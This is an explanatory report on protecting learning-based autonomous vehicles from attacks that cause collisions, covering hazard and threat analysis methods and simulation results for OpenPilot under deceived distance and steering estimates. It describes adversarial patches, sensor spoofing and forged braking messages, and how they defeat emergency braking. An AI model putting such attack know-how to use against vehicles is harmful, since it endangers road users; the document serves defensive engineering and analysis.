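# Securing learning-based autonomous systems against attacks that cause safety failures

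## Safety, security and learned functions in machines that act

Cars, drones, robots and aircraft increasingly sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without waiting for a person. Learned models, software that engineers train on examples instead of programming with hand-written rules, now do much of this work. These models sometimes give wrong outputs by accident, and an attacker can often cause wrong outputs deliberately. In a machine that moves, either kind of error can lead to a collision. Protecting these machines from attack draws on safety and security engineering, which developed separately and still use different methods.

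### From the camera to the brake

The simplest case is one car following another on a highway. The driver of the rear car has switched on adaptive cruise control, a function that holds a chosen speed and slows down when a slower vehicle appears ahead. In many cars, the core of this function is a deep neural network (DNN), the most common kind of learned model. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the steps below; prediction is an extra step in systems that handle more than the car ahead.

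| Step | What happens in the following car | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera, in some cars with a radar, records the road ahead | No |
| Perception | A neural network finds the car ahead and estimates its distance and relative speed | Yes |
| Tracking and fusion | A filter combines readings from different sensors and moments into one steady estimate | Usually not |
| Prediction | Software forecasts where nearby vehicles will be in a few seconds | Often |
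| Planning | A planner computes several speed profiles, and the system picks the one with the lowest speed and risk | Not here, but increasingly elsewhere |
| Control | A controller turns the profile into a throttle or brake command | No |
| Actuation | The engine and brakes carry out the command | No |

The car's new speed and position determine the next camera image, so the chain is a loop and an early error spreads through it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, points out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If the planner receives a distance of 60 metres, it plans for that distance even if the true gap is different.

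Manufacturers are now merging these steps. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the move to end-to-end models, single networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering and acceleration. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, when one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code between the cameras and the actuators. Developers first train such a model to copy human driving, then refine it with rewards for safe behaviour in rare situations. A pure end-to-end model is harder to check than a modular system because it need not produce a list of objects and a planned path that another component can inspect. Some systems classed as end-to-end still produce intermediate outputs. The network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, outputs lane lines and an estimate of where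 the lead vehicle is.

According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), language models, and models that handle both images and text, increasingly serve as the "brain" of a robot, which makes its instructions and reasoning a target alongside its sensors. The term *cognitive function* covers all these cases. It means a part of the machine that perceives, predicts, plans or decides, usually with a learned model. The term follows *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020), which divides such systems into perception, deliberation and execution, and defines them by their behaviour rather than the technology inside.

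### Brakes, monitors and fallbacks

Designers do not simply trust cognitive functions to be right. They state safety limits, and a *safety violation* is a state or event that breaks one, such as a collision, a departure from the lane or too small a gap. A *safety mechanism* is a function that prevents or limits harm when something else fails. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, brakes without the driver when a collision seems imminent. A common design works from the time to collision:

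time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a collision warning and braking system that follows published regulations. The system warns the driver when the time to collision is shorter than the driver's reaction time, set at 2.5 seconds, plus the time the car needs to stop. If the driver does nothing, it applies 90% braking once the time to collision drops below the car's speed (in metres per second) divided by 3.8. Braking rises to 95% when the divisor is 5.8 and to 100% when it is 9.8. If a car at 50 miles per hour is behind one doing 30, the gap closes at about 9 metres per second, so braking starts when the time to collision is 5.9 seconds and the gap is about 53 metres. At the same closing speed, full braking would start at about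 20 metres.

OpenPilot also has a cruder check, in the firmware of the device that connects it to the car. In the simulated copy by Chen's team, this check blocks any command to accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared or brake at more than 3.5. This limits how violent a mistake can be, but the check doesn't test whether a command suits the situation, so it allows a gentle acceleration towards a stationary truck.

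A *runtime monitor* watches a system in operation and decides whether to intervene. When it does, a *fallback* takes over, which is a simpler behaviour or controller for when the main one can't be trusted, often a controlled stop. *CoSafe* (2026) combines the two for automated cars in mixed traffic. A roadside unit checks the cars' intended paths for four hazards (collision, stop-signal violations, deadlock and stalling) and sends the endangered cars safer, coordinated paths, with cautious braking as the fallback. The scheme assumes that perception and motion prediction are accurate, and an attacker can target either one.

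### Harm without intent and harm by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect accidental corruption. The checksum is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one. The sender then needs an authentication code, which does the same job but requires a secret key.

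Much of safety engineering, like a checksum, guards against random faults. Engineers treat hardware faults as random, estimate how often they occur and add protection until the expected rate of harm is low enough. If two sensors fail independently, each on one trip in a thousand, both fail on one trip in a million. That figure no longer applies when an attacker targets both sensors at once, or the software that combines them. A failure of several supposedly independent parts from one cause is called a *common-cause failure*, and a competent attacker is such a cause. Khan and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion, which designers add for robustness, itself becomes a point of attack.

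Attackers also choose when to act, which matters because making a car accelerate on an empty road does little. When Zhou and colleagues attacked OpenPilot's cruise control at the moments a hazard analysis had identified as most critical, they caused 28.6 times as many hazards as attacks at random times did. Testing with randomly injected faults would therefore have made the system look far more robust against this attacker than it was.

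Amorim, Schneider and colleagues, engineers at two European research institutes, hold that the likelihood of an attack is impossible to measure meaningfully because motives change over time. "Impossible" may be too strong in general, since insurers do price burglary, but for a new attack on a new kind of machine there are no past cases to count. The researchers add that safety engineers would ideally never change a system after deployment, whereas a security team may have to update it the day after it goes into production. Wide use of a standard component makes its failure rates known to safety engineers, but it also lets attackers exploit any weakness in the component wherever it is installed.

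Some researchers and engineers do not separate safety from security by intent. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) reviews the older terminology of dependable computing, in which a fault causes an error in the system's internal state, and the error can lead to an externally visible failure. Faults may be random or deliberate, so an attack is a kind of fault. Some system-safety engineers go further and define safety as freedom from loss, whatever its cause. This definition is sensible for designing a brake, since a collision does the same harm whether or not someone intended it. Problems arise when someone applies a failure rate for random faults to deliberate ones.

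### Adversarial attacks

An *adversarial attack* is a change made to a learned model's input in order to cause a wrong output. In the classic laboratory form, the attacker alters each pixel of an image by no more than a small fixed amount, so the picture looks the same to a person but the model's output changes. This form requires access to the image data inside the machine, but others require access only to the road. An attacker can print a patch and fix it to the back of a truck or lay it on the asphalt. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal, such as light that a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) registers as a nonexistent obstacle. An attacker can also place a real object in the scene that several sensors misread at once.

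Any result about such attacks depends on the *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Zhou's team mostly assumed an attacker who knows the cruise control thoroughly and can alter live camera images. A vandal with a sticker has neither that knowledge nor that access. Changes in distance, angle and light often spoil physical attacks, and a vandal can defeat a stop sign simply by removing it. The survey by Khan and colleagues covers 48 studies and 20 distinct methods of attack, but most of the studies target a single type of sensor. It lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps, so the literature is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would on public roads.

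### Four ways the two concerns become entangled

With no human in the loop, a security problem in an autonomous machine can immediately become a safety problem. A car in traffic has only seconds to respond, while Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) note in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* that the remote centres where experts handle security incidents sometimes need days or weeks to resolve one.

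Chen and colleagues consider an attack that can cause a safety violation. A patch on the rear of the lead car corrupts the following car's distance estimate once the two are within about 80 metres of each other. If the estimate is too long, the cruise control maintains speed or accelerates, and the following car may hit the one ahead.

**An attack disables or deceives a safety mechanism.** Emergency braking uses the same deceived network as the cruise control in some car models and its own sensor in others. Suppose it shares the network's distance estimate, the speeds are 50 and 30 miles per hour as before, and the patch adds 15 metres to the estimate, one of the errors that Chen's team injected. Braking that should start at 53 metres then starts at 38. That is still enough distance at those speeds, but a larger error or a lead car that brakes hard uses up the margin. An intruder can also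 attack the backup directly. Menon and Vidalis mention a breach that disables the secondary system that a design relies on for redundancy.

**An attacker can cause harm by triggering a safety mechanism that works as intended.** For example, a phantom obstacle makes a car brake suddenly, and the driver behind has no warning. Triggering the mechanism does not require a false signal. Hamad and Steinhorst describe self-driving cars that might get through a traffic jam faster by moving closer to other vehicles until those vehicles' safety routines make them give way. This would be legal, and the car might have learned to do it without anyone intending harm.

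**A security measure can create a hazard.** An attack detector that stops the car on a false alarm leaves a stationary vehicle in moving traffic. Hardening a model can cause less obvious harm. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive adversarial training, which teaches a model with attacked examples, may lower its accuracy on the ordinary inputs that make up nearly all driving. Security measures can also reduce *availability*, the system's ability to keep doing its task when it is safe to do so. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, gives the example of a car that sits at the roadside in every uncertain situation, which is safe but not dependable.

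### How the professions came to work apart

System safety began in weapons and space programmes. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), nuclear power and commercial aviation introduced new technology cautiously and changed designs slowly, while defence and space projects kept adopting unproven technology with few chances to test it, so they needed a different approach. The Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s came before system safety was a recognised field.

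Computer security grew out of information systems, where a breach usually costs money and the amount of protection is largely a business decision. Safety engineering grew out of embedded systems, and safety engineers insist that an unacceptable risk must be reduced. *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats* notes that for decades researchers mostly studied security separately from safety and reliability.

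Attempts to combine safety and security engineering began in the early 1990s, but they have affected published research more than industry. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, find that companies still have separate standards and processes for each, often under different teams and authorities. British safety practice requires engineers to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice* describes this test as hard to define for cyber security.

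Specialists in machine learning form a third group. Putzer and Wozniak report that good practice long kept learned models out of safety-relevant functions, so neither of the older professions has long experience with them. Flammini and colleagues found that the research communities for dependable computing, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI overlap heavily in substance but share very few formal terms. Within a company, the gap can also be organisational. The IET observes that responsibility for the combined risk often comes together only at a level too senior for technical detail. A security team can then specify an alarm that stops the car before the safety team has considered where it would stop.

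## Analysing hazards and attackers together

In a joint analysis, the people who specify an alarm and the people who worry about where the car will stop work from one list. The work has six steps:

1. List the harms to people, such as a pedestrian struck or a passenger thrown forward, before thinking about components or known attacks.
2. For each harm, find the cognitive functions whose error could cause it, and write down the error: an object missed, a distance too long, an object that isn't there.
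3. Write a threat model for each error.
4. Rate the risk from the seriousness of the harm and the difficulty of the attack.
5. Choose measures that prevent the attack, detect it or limit its effect.
6. Put every chosen measure back through the analysis from step 1, as a new part that can fail, raise a false alarm or come under attack itself.

Many published methods leave out the sixth step. Šurković, Hanić and colleagues found in *Towards Attack Models in Autonomous Systems of Systems* that most methods consider safety and security in parallel, without feeding the results of one back into the other. Their example is a runtime monitor, which introduces its own vulnerabilities and so must be included in the attack analysis.

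### Rating a hazard

Carmakers already do part of this work under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. In a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation, such as brakes that don't respond while a child is crossing, and rate the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injury). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means people could hardly avoid the harm by reacting.

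A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development has to be. Except for the zero classes, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall not brake hard without an obstacle".

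Learned perception fits this scheme badly. A HARA covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, but a network that fails to detect a patched truck has no broken part. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. However, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

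*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that controllability is also hard to rate when nobody is driving. Rating everything C3 is cautious but not always right, because the ISO definition quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) refers to all the people involved, including the driver behind, who may be able to react. Even so, when *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) rates the same threats for manually driven and autonomous vehicles that carry AI agents, several rise from low or medium severity to high or critical without human oversight.

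### Rating an attack

Security teams follow a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and its method is *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the sequence. The team lists assets, such as the messages that carry the distance to the car ahead, and the damage that would follow if someone altered or blocked them. It rates the impact of that damage from negligible to severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. It then traces the paths an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Berdich and Groza, in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, use this formula:

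risk = 1 + impact × feasibility

Each rating is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2, from lowest to highest, so a severe harm by a highly feasible path scores 5.

Feasibility is the weakest part of the formula. The standard gives three example ways to rate it. The simplest depends only on where the attacker has to be, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. Another uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou show that this method always puts physical attacks in the lowest class, because they can score at most 0.91 and the class extends to 1.05.

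The remaining approach adds up points for what the attack requires. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table below applies this approach to a printed patch that makes a car misjudge its distance to a truck. The levels are illustrative, and the car's perception network is assumed to be public, as OpenPilot's is.

| Factor | Possible points | First attacker | Follower with a published pattern |
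|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0–19 | 17 (up to six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0–11 | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total and feasibility | | 24, low | 5, high |

If the harm is severe, the risk rises from 3 to 5 once someone publishes the pattern, even though the patch and the car are the same in both columns. An analyst who considers only the attacker's location, and classes the patch as physical access because someone has to stick it on a truck, gets a risk of 1. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of a similar sticker as medium, which gives a risk of 4 in this formula. They acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement, not incident data.

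Breier and Hou found the same spread for attacks on hardware. Disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses received all four feasibility ratings, depending on who was attacking and how much information was already public. Ratings that vary this much can help a team decide which attacks to examine first, but they are a poor reason to stop examining an attack.

### Why exposure fails under attack

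Engineers estimate exposure from ordinary driving. Suppose a car is standing just past a blind bend on a fast road. Most drivers meet this situation less than once a year, so its exposure class is E1. If an approaching driverless car overlooks the standing car, the severity is S3 and the controllability is C3. These classes add up to 7, so the hazard gets ASIL A, the mildest level. If someone parks the car there on purpose, with a patch on the back, the situation arises whenever that person wants it to. With exposure at E4, the sum is 10 and the same hazard gets ASIL D.

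Failure rates mislead in the same way. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives the example of the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. The bus very rarely fails by accident, but an intruder with access can easily block it.

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, model the attacker's choice directly. They describe driving software as a set of states, such as lane keeping, decelerating and stopped. In each state the attacker can force a chosen action with some probability α, and otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway. So, under attack:

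probability of the action = α + (1 − α) × its normal probability

If a car normally brakes sharply in 1% of such moments and α is 30%, the probability of sharp braking under attack is 30.7%. The attack accounts for all but 0.7 of a percentage point of this, so the normal frequency hardly matters unless α is very small. Choi and colleagues assume values for α and do not measure them, so designers can't use their model to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

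Exposure is still somewhat meaningful when the attacker can't choose the moment of the attack. A patch left on the asphalt acts on whichever cars pass, and ordinary traffic determines how many of them have a truck close behind. For a targeted attack, it is better to leave exposure out, as a group of Bosch engineers do in *Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* (Förster, Loderhose and colleagues, 2019). They copy each safety goal from the HARA into the TARA as an extra security goal and rate how feasible it would be for an attacker to violate it. They take the seriousness of the violation from the severity and controllability ratings that the safety engineers have already assigned.

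### Joint methods and what they do with learned components

PAS 11281 is a 2018 British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher describe its seven-step risk assessment and apply one step, a security-informed hazard and operability study (Hazop), to a research vehicle. In a Hazop, a team goes through the connections in a design one by one, using guidewords such as "none", "more" or "late" to ask what would happen if the data deviated. The security-informed version adds guidewords for malicious acts and includes security experts in the team. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, reasoning that anyone can buy one and practise on it.

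The team concentrated on the connections into and out of the learned components (object detection and fusion). One entry in the resulting hazard log lists both a hardware fault and an attack among its causes. The hazard in that entry comes from a safety mechanism that makes the vehicle stop in an emergency when its advanced cruise control fails, because stopping too often is dangerous. They recommended checking that the camera feed is alive and the image quality is good.

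A Hazop treats the network as a box with data going in and coming out, so it readily finds the error "distance: more" but doesn't identify which inputs would produce it or how hard they are to make. Both checks above would miss an adversarial patch on a truck, for example, because the camera would still deliver a live, sharp image.

STPA-Sec is the security extension of *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as working backward from losses to safety constraints, then to the controllers that enforce those constraints and the ways the controllers can fail. When analysts add a controller, they repeat the process on the changed design, so STPA already includes the sixth step of the procedure.

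Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, applied STPA to emergency braking in a driverless car. They began with three accidents: hitting something that can move, hitting something that can't, and injuring the passengers without a collision, for example by braking too hard. They then identified braking commands as unsafe if they were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. To find causes, they took each part of the control loop (sensors, controller, actuator and the controlled process) and considered information that was missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. For every combination, they considered four possible reasons: spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure.

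Attacks and faults therefore appear in the same table. The team considered writing separate safety and security reports but combined them because a spoofed speed reading leads to a crash just as a broken sensor does. A safety failure can also create a security risk. If a delayed sensor reading keeps the brakes on after the danger has passed, the car halts needlessly, and an observer might learn something about the people inside.

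The method is less useful for the learned components. Sharma and colleagues list a performance fault in image processing as a cause, but their published analysis does not look further into the network. They also assume that predicted paths for surrounding road users are available, so the analysis leaves out path prediction, which is often learned. They do count their assumptions as residual risk.

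STPA-Sec doesn't rate risks, so analysts get a long list of causes with no order of priority. Šurković and colleagues also note that it isn't aligned with any standard. Software support is limited too. *SAMD* (2026), a study of medical devices with learned components, reviews the available tools and finds that several cover only device failures. End-to-end driving has also received less attention. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), earlier STPA studies dealt mainly with particular modules of conventional driving systems.

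SAHARA, short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, stays closest to what carmakers already do. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) lists its steps, starting with a normal HARA by the safety engineers. The analysts then look for threats with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They score each threat for the resources and know-how it requires and for its criticality, and combine the scores into a security level. Threats with a criticality above 2, which may violate a safety goal, go forward to the safety analysis.

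This is quick, and it gives the two teams a fixed point of contact. But a threat that the analysts underrate on that one score never reaches a safety engineer. *strideSEA* (2025) adds that SAHARA assesses impact only qualitatively and doesn't lead to recommended controls. SAHARA also has no special treatment of learned components. STRIDE comes from software analysis, and an analyst has to think of the patched truck unaided before entering it under spoofing.

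Pavlitska and colleagues start from the learned model instead. They take five known limitations of neural networks (poor generalisation, high computing demands, opaque decisions, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input) and assess each using a HARA and a TARA together. They rate implausible outputs as a fairly low safety concern but a higher security concern, since an attacker can insert an object that makes no physical sense and the network may accept it. They could easily have missed this difference if they had done the two analyses separately.

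Analysing a car that relies on learned perception takes more than one method. STPA-Sec is the best of these at finding dangerous commands, and a list of the neural network's limitations helps explain how perception could produce them. A TARA can then rank the results, provided someone keeps its feasibility ratings up to date.

### Emergency braking deceived in two directions

A driverless car might have a camera and a radar. A neural network finds objects in the camera image, and software merges them with the radar readings into one list. The car's internal network carries this list to both the planner and the emergency braking. An attacker can make an obstacle disappear from the list or a false one appear on it.

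Berdich and Groza's TARA of emergency braking has a single entry for "unexpected activation or deactivation of the brakes", which it rates as severe. Combining the two errors is adequate for assigning a risk value but less helpful for choosing measures, because they hurt different people and call for opposite remedies. The table below separates them and lists each once as an attack on the camera and once as an attack on the internal network.

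| Attack | Harm | Deceived function | Attacker's access | Existing safety mechanism | Does it share the deceived input? | Countermeasure, and the new harm it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle hidden from the camera | The car hits a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian | Object detection misses the object or overestimates its distance | A printed patch on the object, with no contact with the car | Emergency braking | Yes, it reads the same list | A second braking function that uses only radar. It may brake for a metal bridge or a drain cover, and the car behind runs into this one |
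| Obstacle removed from the messages | The same | The planner, which receives a false list from correct perception | Diagnostic port, mobile connection or software update | Emergency braking | Yes, it reads the same messages | Authentication of every message. After a key or clock fault the car rejects genuine messages and can't see obstacles |
| Obstacle invented for the camera | The car behind runs into this one, or hard braking injures passengers | Object detection reports something that isn't there | A printed or projected figure near the road | None in this car, because emergency braking carries out the error. The car behind may brake in time | No, the car behind has its own sensors or driver | Hard braking only if the radar confirms the object. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian whom the radar detects poorly |
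| Braking request forged | The same | None. The brakes obey a false command | Diagnostic port, mobile connection or software update | None in this car, as above | No, as above | An attack detector that brings the car to a controlled stop. A false alarm may stop it in the middle of a junction |

The two camera attacks call for opposite designs. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a combination of attack steps is as feasible as its hardest step if the attacker needs all of them, and as feasible as its easiest if any one is enough. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, the attacker must deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle, but only the weaker one to invent an obstacle. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true. No voting rule for two sensors makes both attacks harder, so the designer has to decide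 which harm is worse at a given speed. The feasibility rule also assumes that deceiving each sensor takes a separate step, but a single object that misleads both would defeat either arrangement.

A compromise might be to brake gently when one sensor reports an object and hard when both do. In step 6, the team puts this idea back through the analysis. A person with a projector can now slow the car whenever they like, which is a nuisance in a city street and dangerous on a motorway where trucks are following closely. Choi and colleagues describe a similar shift. If a car tends to brake for hazards, one minor ghost obstacle is enough to stop it. If engineers tune it to drive around obstacles, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes, which is harder. But the car also changes lanes more often, and each change needs its own entry in the hazard analysis. The analysis can end when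 a pass through it reveals no new harm that the team is unwilling to accept.

Ratings can also depend on assumptions about the vehicle. Berdich and Groza rate the impact of losing a signal as only moderate, because a warning light can alert the driver, who can still brake. If the attack path is highly feasible, the risk is 3. If a manufacturer uses the same braking unit in a driverless car, there is no driver to respond to the warning, so the impact becomes severe and the risk rises to 5.

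### How the analysis goes wrong

A common mistake is for safety and security teams to keep separate risk lists. Förster and colleagues observe that security analyses often lack systematic input from functional safety. In the example above, a safety team would list "fails to brake" and choose the second, radar-based braking function. A security team would list "forged braking request" and choose the detector that stops the car. Neither list would include the risk that the radar function brakes for a bridge and the detector classifies this as an attack, stopping the car needlessly. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the centre of a junction could be a hazardous place to stop. One remedy is to link the two lists entry by entry. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), every attack description includes how the attack could violate a particular safety goal, which makes it easy to spot attacks with no linked goal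 and goals that no attack covers.

The other failure is to rate an attack infeasible and never revisit the rating. Berdich and Groza give a corrupted software update a low feasibility because it would take several experts to design one. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider. But an EU risk assessment of connected vehicles, NISCG (2026), lists among its top risks a supplier that acts under government or military pressure and sends malicious changes through normal over-the-air updates. Such a supplier already has the experts and access needed for the same attack.

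Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that keeps a risk because of such an assumption records the reason as a cybersecurity claim, which Breier and Hou note can be monitored. The claim is of little use unless someone watches for the event that would invalidate the assumption. For a printed patch, that event is the publication of a working pattern, and for a hardware attack it may be the sale of a cheap tool. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically during operation, and also whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats arrives. A retrained perception network is a changed component, so after each retraining the company should review the ratings that relied on the old version.

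## Measuring what existing safety mechanisms do when perception is deceived

A hazard table can show that emergency braking uses the same falsified list of objects as the planner, but not how many collisions the braking would still prevent or whether a second mechanism would help or interfere. Designers should measure these effects before adding a defence, because every new defence introduces hazards and the mechanisms already in the car may cover part of the problem.

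Measuring this requires a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's outputs move the machine and so change what it senses next. Engineers inject an error from their hazard analysis and let the car keep driving. They count the accidents with every mechanism off, then with each mechanism on alone, then with combinations. Two simulation studies from 2025 roughly follow this plan. One feeds false distances and lane positions to a camera-based assistance system, and the other hides, adds and moves objects in a lidar's output.

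### A false distance and a false lane

Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car travelled at 50 mph and approached slower traffic from 60 or 230 metres away. In four of the six scenarios, the traffic ahead held a steady 30 mph, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, a car cut in or the nearer of two cars moved out of the lane. They ran each scenario ten times at each distance, which gave 120 runs per attack and 360 for the three attacks.

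The team changed the perception network's output instead of printing patches, using error sizes that earlier attack studies had reported. The distance attack adds 10 metres to the estimated gap when the true gap is under 80 metres, 15 metres when it is under 25, and 38 metres when it is under 20. The steering attack changes the curvature of the car's intended path by 3% when the car drives over a patch on the road. The third attack combines the two. This method assumes that the patch works every time, so the results describe what happens after a successful deception, not how often deception succeeds.

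Three mechanisms could intervene:

- Emergency braking used either the deceived distance or the true distance from an independent source.
- OpenPilot's command limits blocked excessive acceleration and braking.
- A simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after a collision warning or a visible problem, such as unexpected acceleration, and steered back when the car came too close to a lane line.

With all the safety mechanisms off, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination of mechanisms prevented, and includes a learned recovery model that the team built for comparison.

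| Active mechanisms | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, limits and braking on deceived distance | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and braking on independent distance | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
| Braking on deceived distance | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| Braking on independent distance | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
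| Learned recovery model | 32.5% | 40% | 23.08% |

Against the distance attack, the source of the braking system's data mattered most. The same braking logic prevented every accident with accurate data and fewer than one in five with inaccurate data. Against the steering attack, the system did about equally well with either source, which makes sense because that attack doesn't change the distance data. Braking helps only incidentally in this case. According to Chen and colleagues, the car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead, and emergency braking stops it before it leaves its lane.

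The 100% is an upper limit, because the simulated independent source always supplied the true distance, which no real radar does. It also applies only to an attacker who ignores the safety mechanisms. Against an attack that Zhou and colleagues designed to evade them, all the interventions together prevented 51.3% of hazards when braking relied on its own camera.

OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the car ahead braked to a stop. OpenPilot might therefore have caused some of the "prevented" accidents even without an attack. No vehicle follows the test car in any of the six situations, so the study could not have recorded a rear-end collision caused by needless braking.

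The published figures contain small errors too. The percentages for the driver alone under the distance attack add up to 92% instead of 100%, probably because 51.17% is a misprint for 59.17%. The 47.27% in the table matches 52 runs out of 110, but no whole number of runs out of 120 gives that percentage.

### Why the deceived brakes stay off

The braking formula accounts for much of the difference between 100% and 19.17%. For example, if a car is travelling at 50 mph, 20 metres behind another travelling at 30 mph, the distance between them shrinks by 8.94 metres per second, and the distance attack adds 38 metres to the estimate of that distance.

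| | Independent distance | Deceived distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the formula | 20 m | 58 m |
| Time to collision | 2.24 s | 6.49 s |
| Relevant threshold at 50 mph | Full braking below 2.28 s | First braking stage below 5.88 s |
| Result | Full braking | No braking |

The added 38 metres don't shrink as the cars get closer, so the estimated gap never falls below 38 metres. If both speeds stay the same, the first braking stage starts at a true gap of 14.6 metres instead of 52.6, and full braking never starts. At a slightly lower speed, there is no braking. For example, the first threshold for a car doing 45 mph is 5.29 seconds, but the formula still gives 5.67 seconds when its bumper touches the car ahead.

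Chen's trigger counts fit this explanation. Braking based on the deceived distance activated in 23 of the 120 runs and prevented the accident each time. It failed only when it did not activate, so stronger brakes would have helped very little.

The error can also release brakes that are already on. UN Regulation 152, whose text is reproduced in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021), sets the requirements for emergency braking in cars and vans. The regulation allows a car to abort emergency braking once the conditions for a collision have passed. When the true gap is 21 metres and the error adds 15 metres, the formula gives 4.0 seconds and the car brakes. One metre later, the error adds 38 metres, and the formula gives 6.5 seconds at the same speeds. Software that recalculates continuously and has no rule to keep the brakes on would release them.

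Whether the deceived car brakes also depends on how the formula is calibrated. An earlier version by Zhou and colleagues divides the car's speed by 2.8 for the first braking stage, where Chen's divides it by 3.8. This raises the threshold at 50 mph to 7.98 seconds, so the deceived car in the example would brake. However, a car with correct data would then start emergency braking while still 71 metres and eight seconds from hitting the slower one. Under Regulation 152, manufacturers are to avoid emergency braking when the driver would not recognise an impending collision. An earlier threshold therefore gives some tolerance to false distances, but it also causes more braking that looks unprovoked.

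The driver can't reliably compensate for the deceived system. Zhou's version warns the driver when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds plus the car's speed (in metres per second) divided by 4.5. At 50 mph this threshold is 7.47 seconds, so the deceived system would still sound the warning at 6.49 seconds. But a driver who first hears it at a true gap of 20 metres, and needs 2.5 seconds to react, brakes about a quarter of a second after the collision.

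Faster reactions have a limited benefit. When Chen's team varied the reaction time, a driver who needed one second prevented 53.33% of accidents under the distance attack, and one who needed 3.5 seconds prevented 41.67%. The difference was much larger under the steering attack, at 77.5% versus 40%. The results didn't decline steadily between those reaction times. A driver who needed 3 seconds did three to four percentage points better than one who needed 2.5 against each single attack, so differences of that size in this study mean little.

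Road conditions matter most under the steering attack. Cutting the road's friction to a quarter of normal, as on ice, reduced the prevention rate from 47.27% to 18.33% under that attack, but only from 50.83% to 43.33% under the distance attack. The driver, the command limits and braking based on the deceived distance were all active in these tests.

### Where the combined mechanisms lose ground

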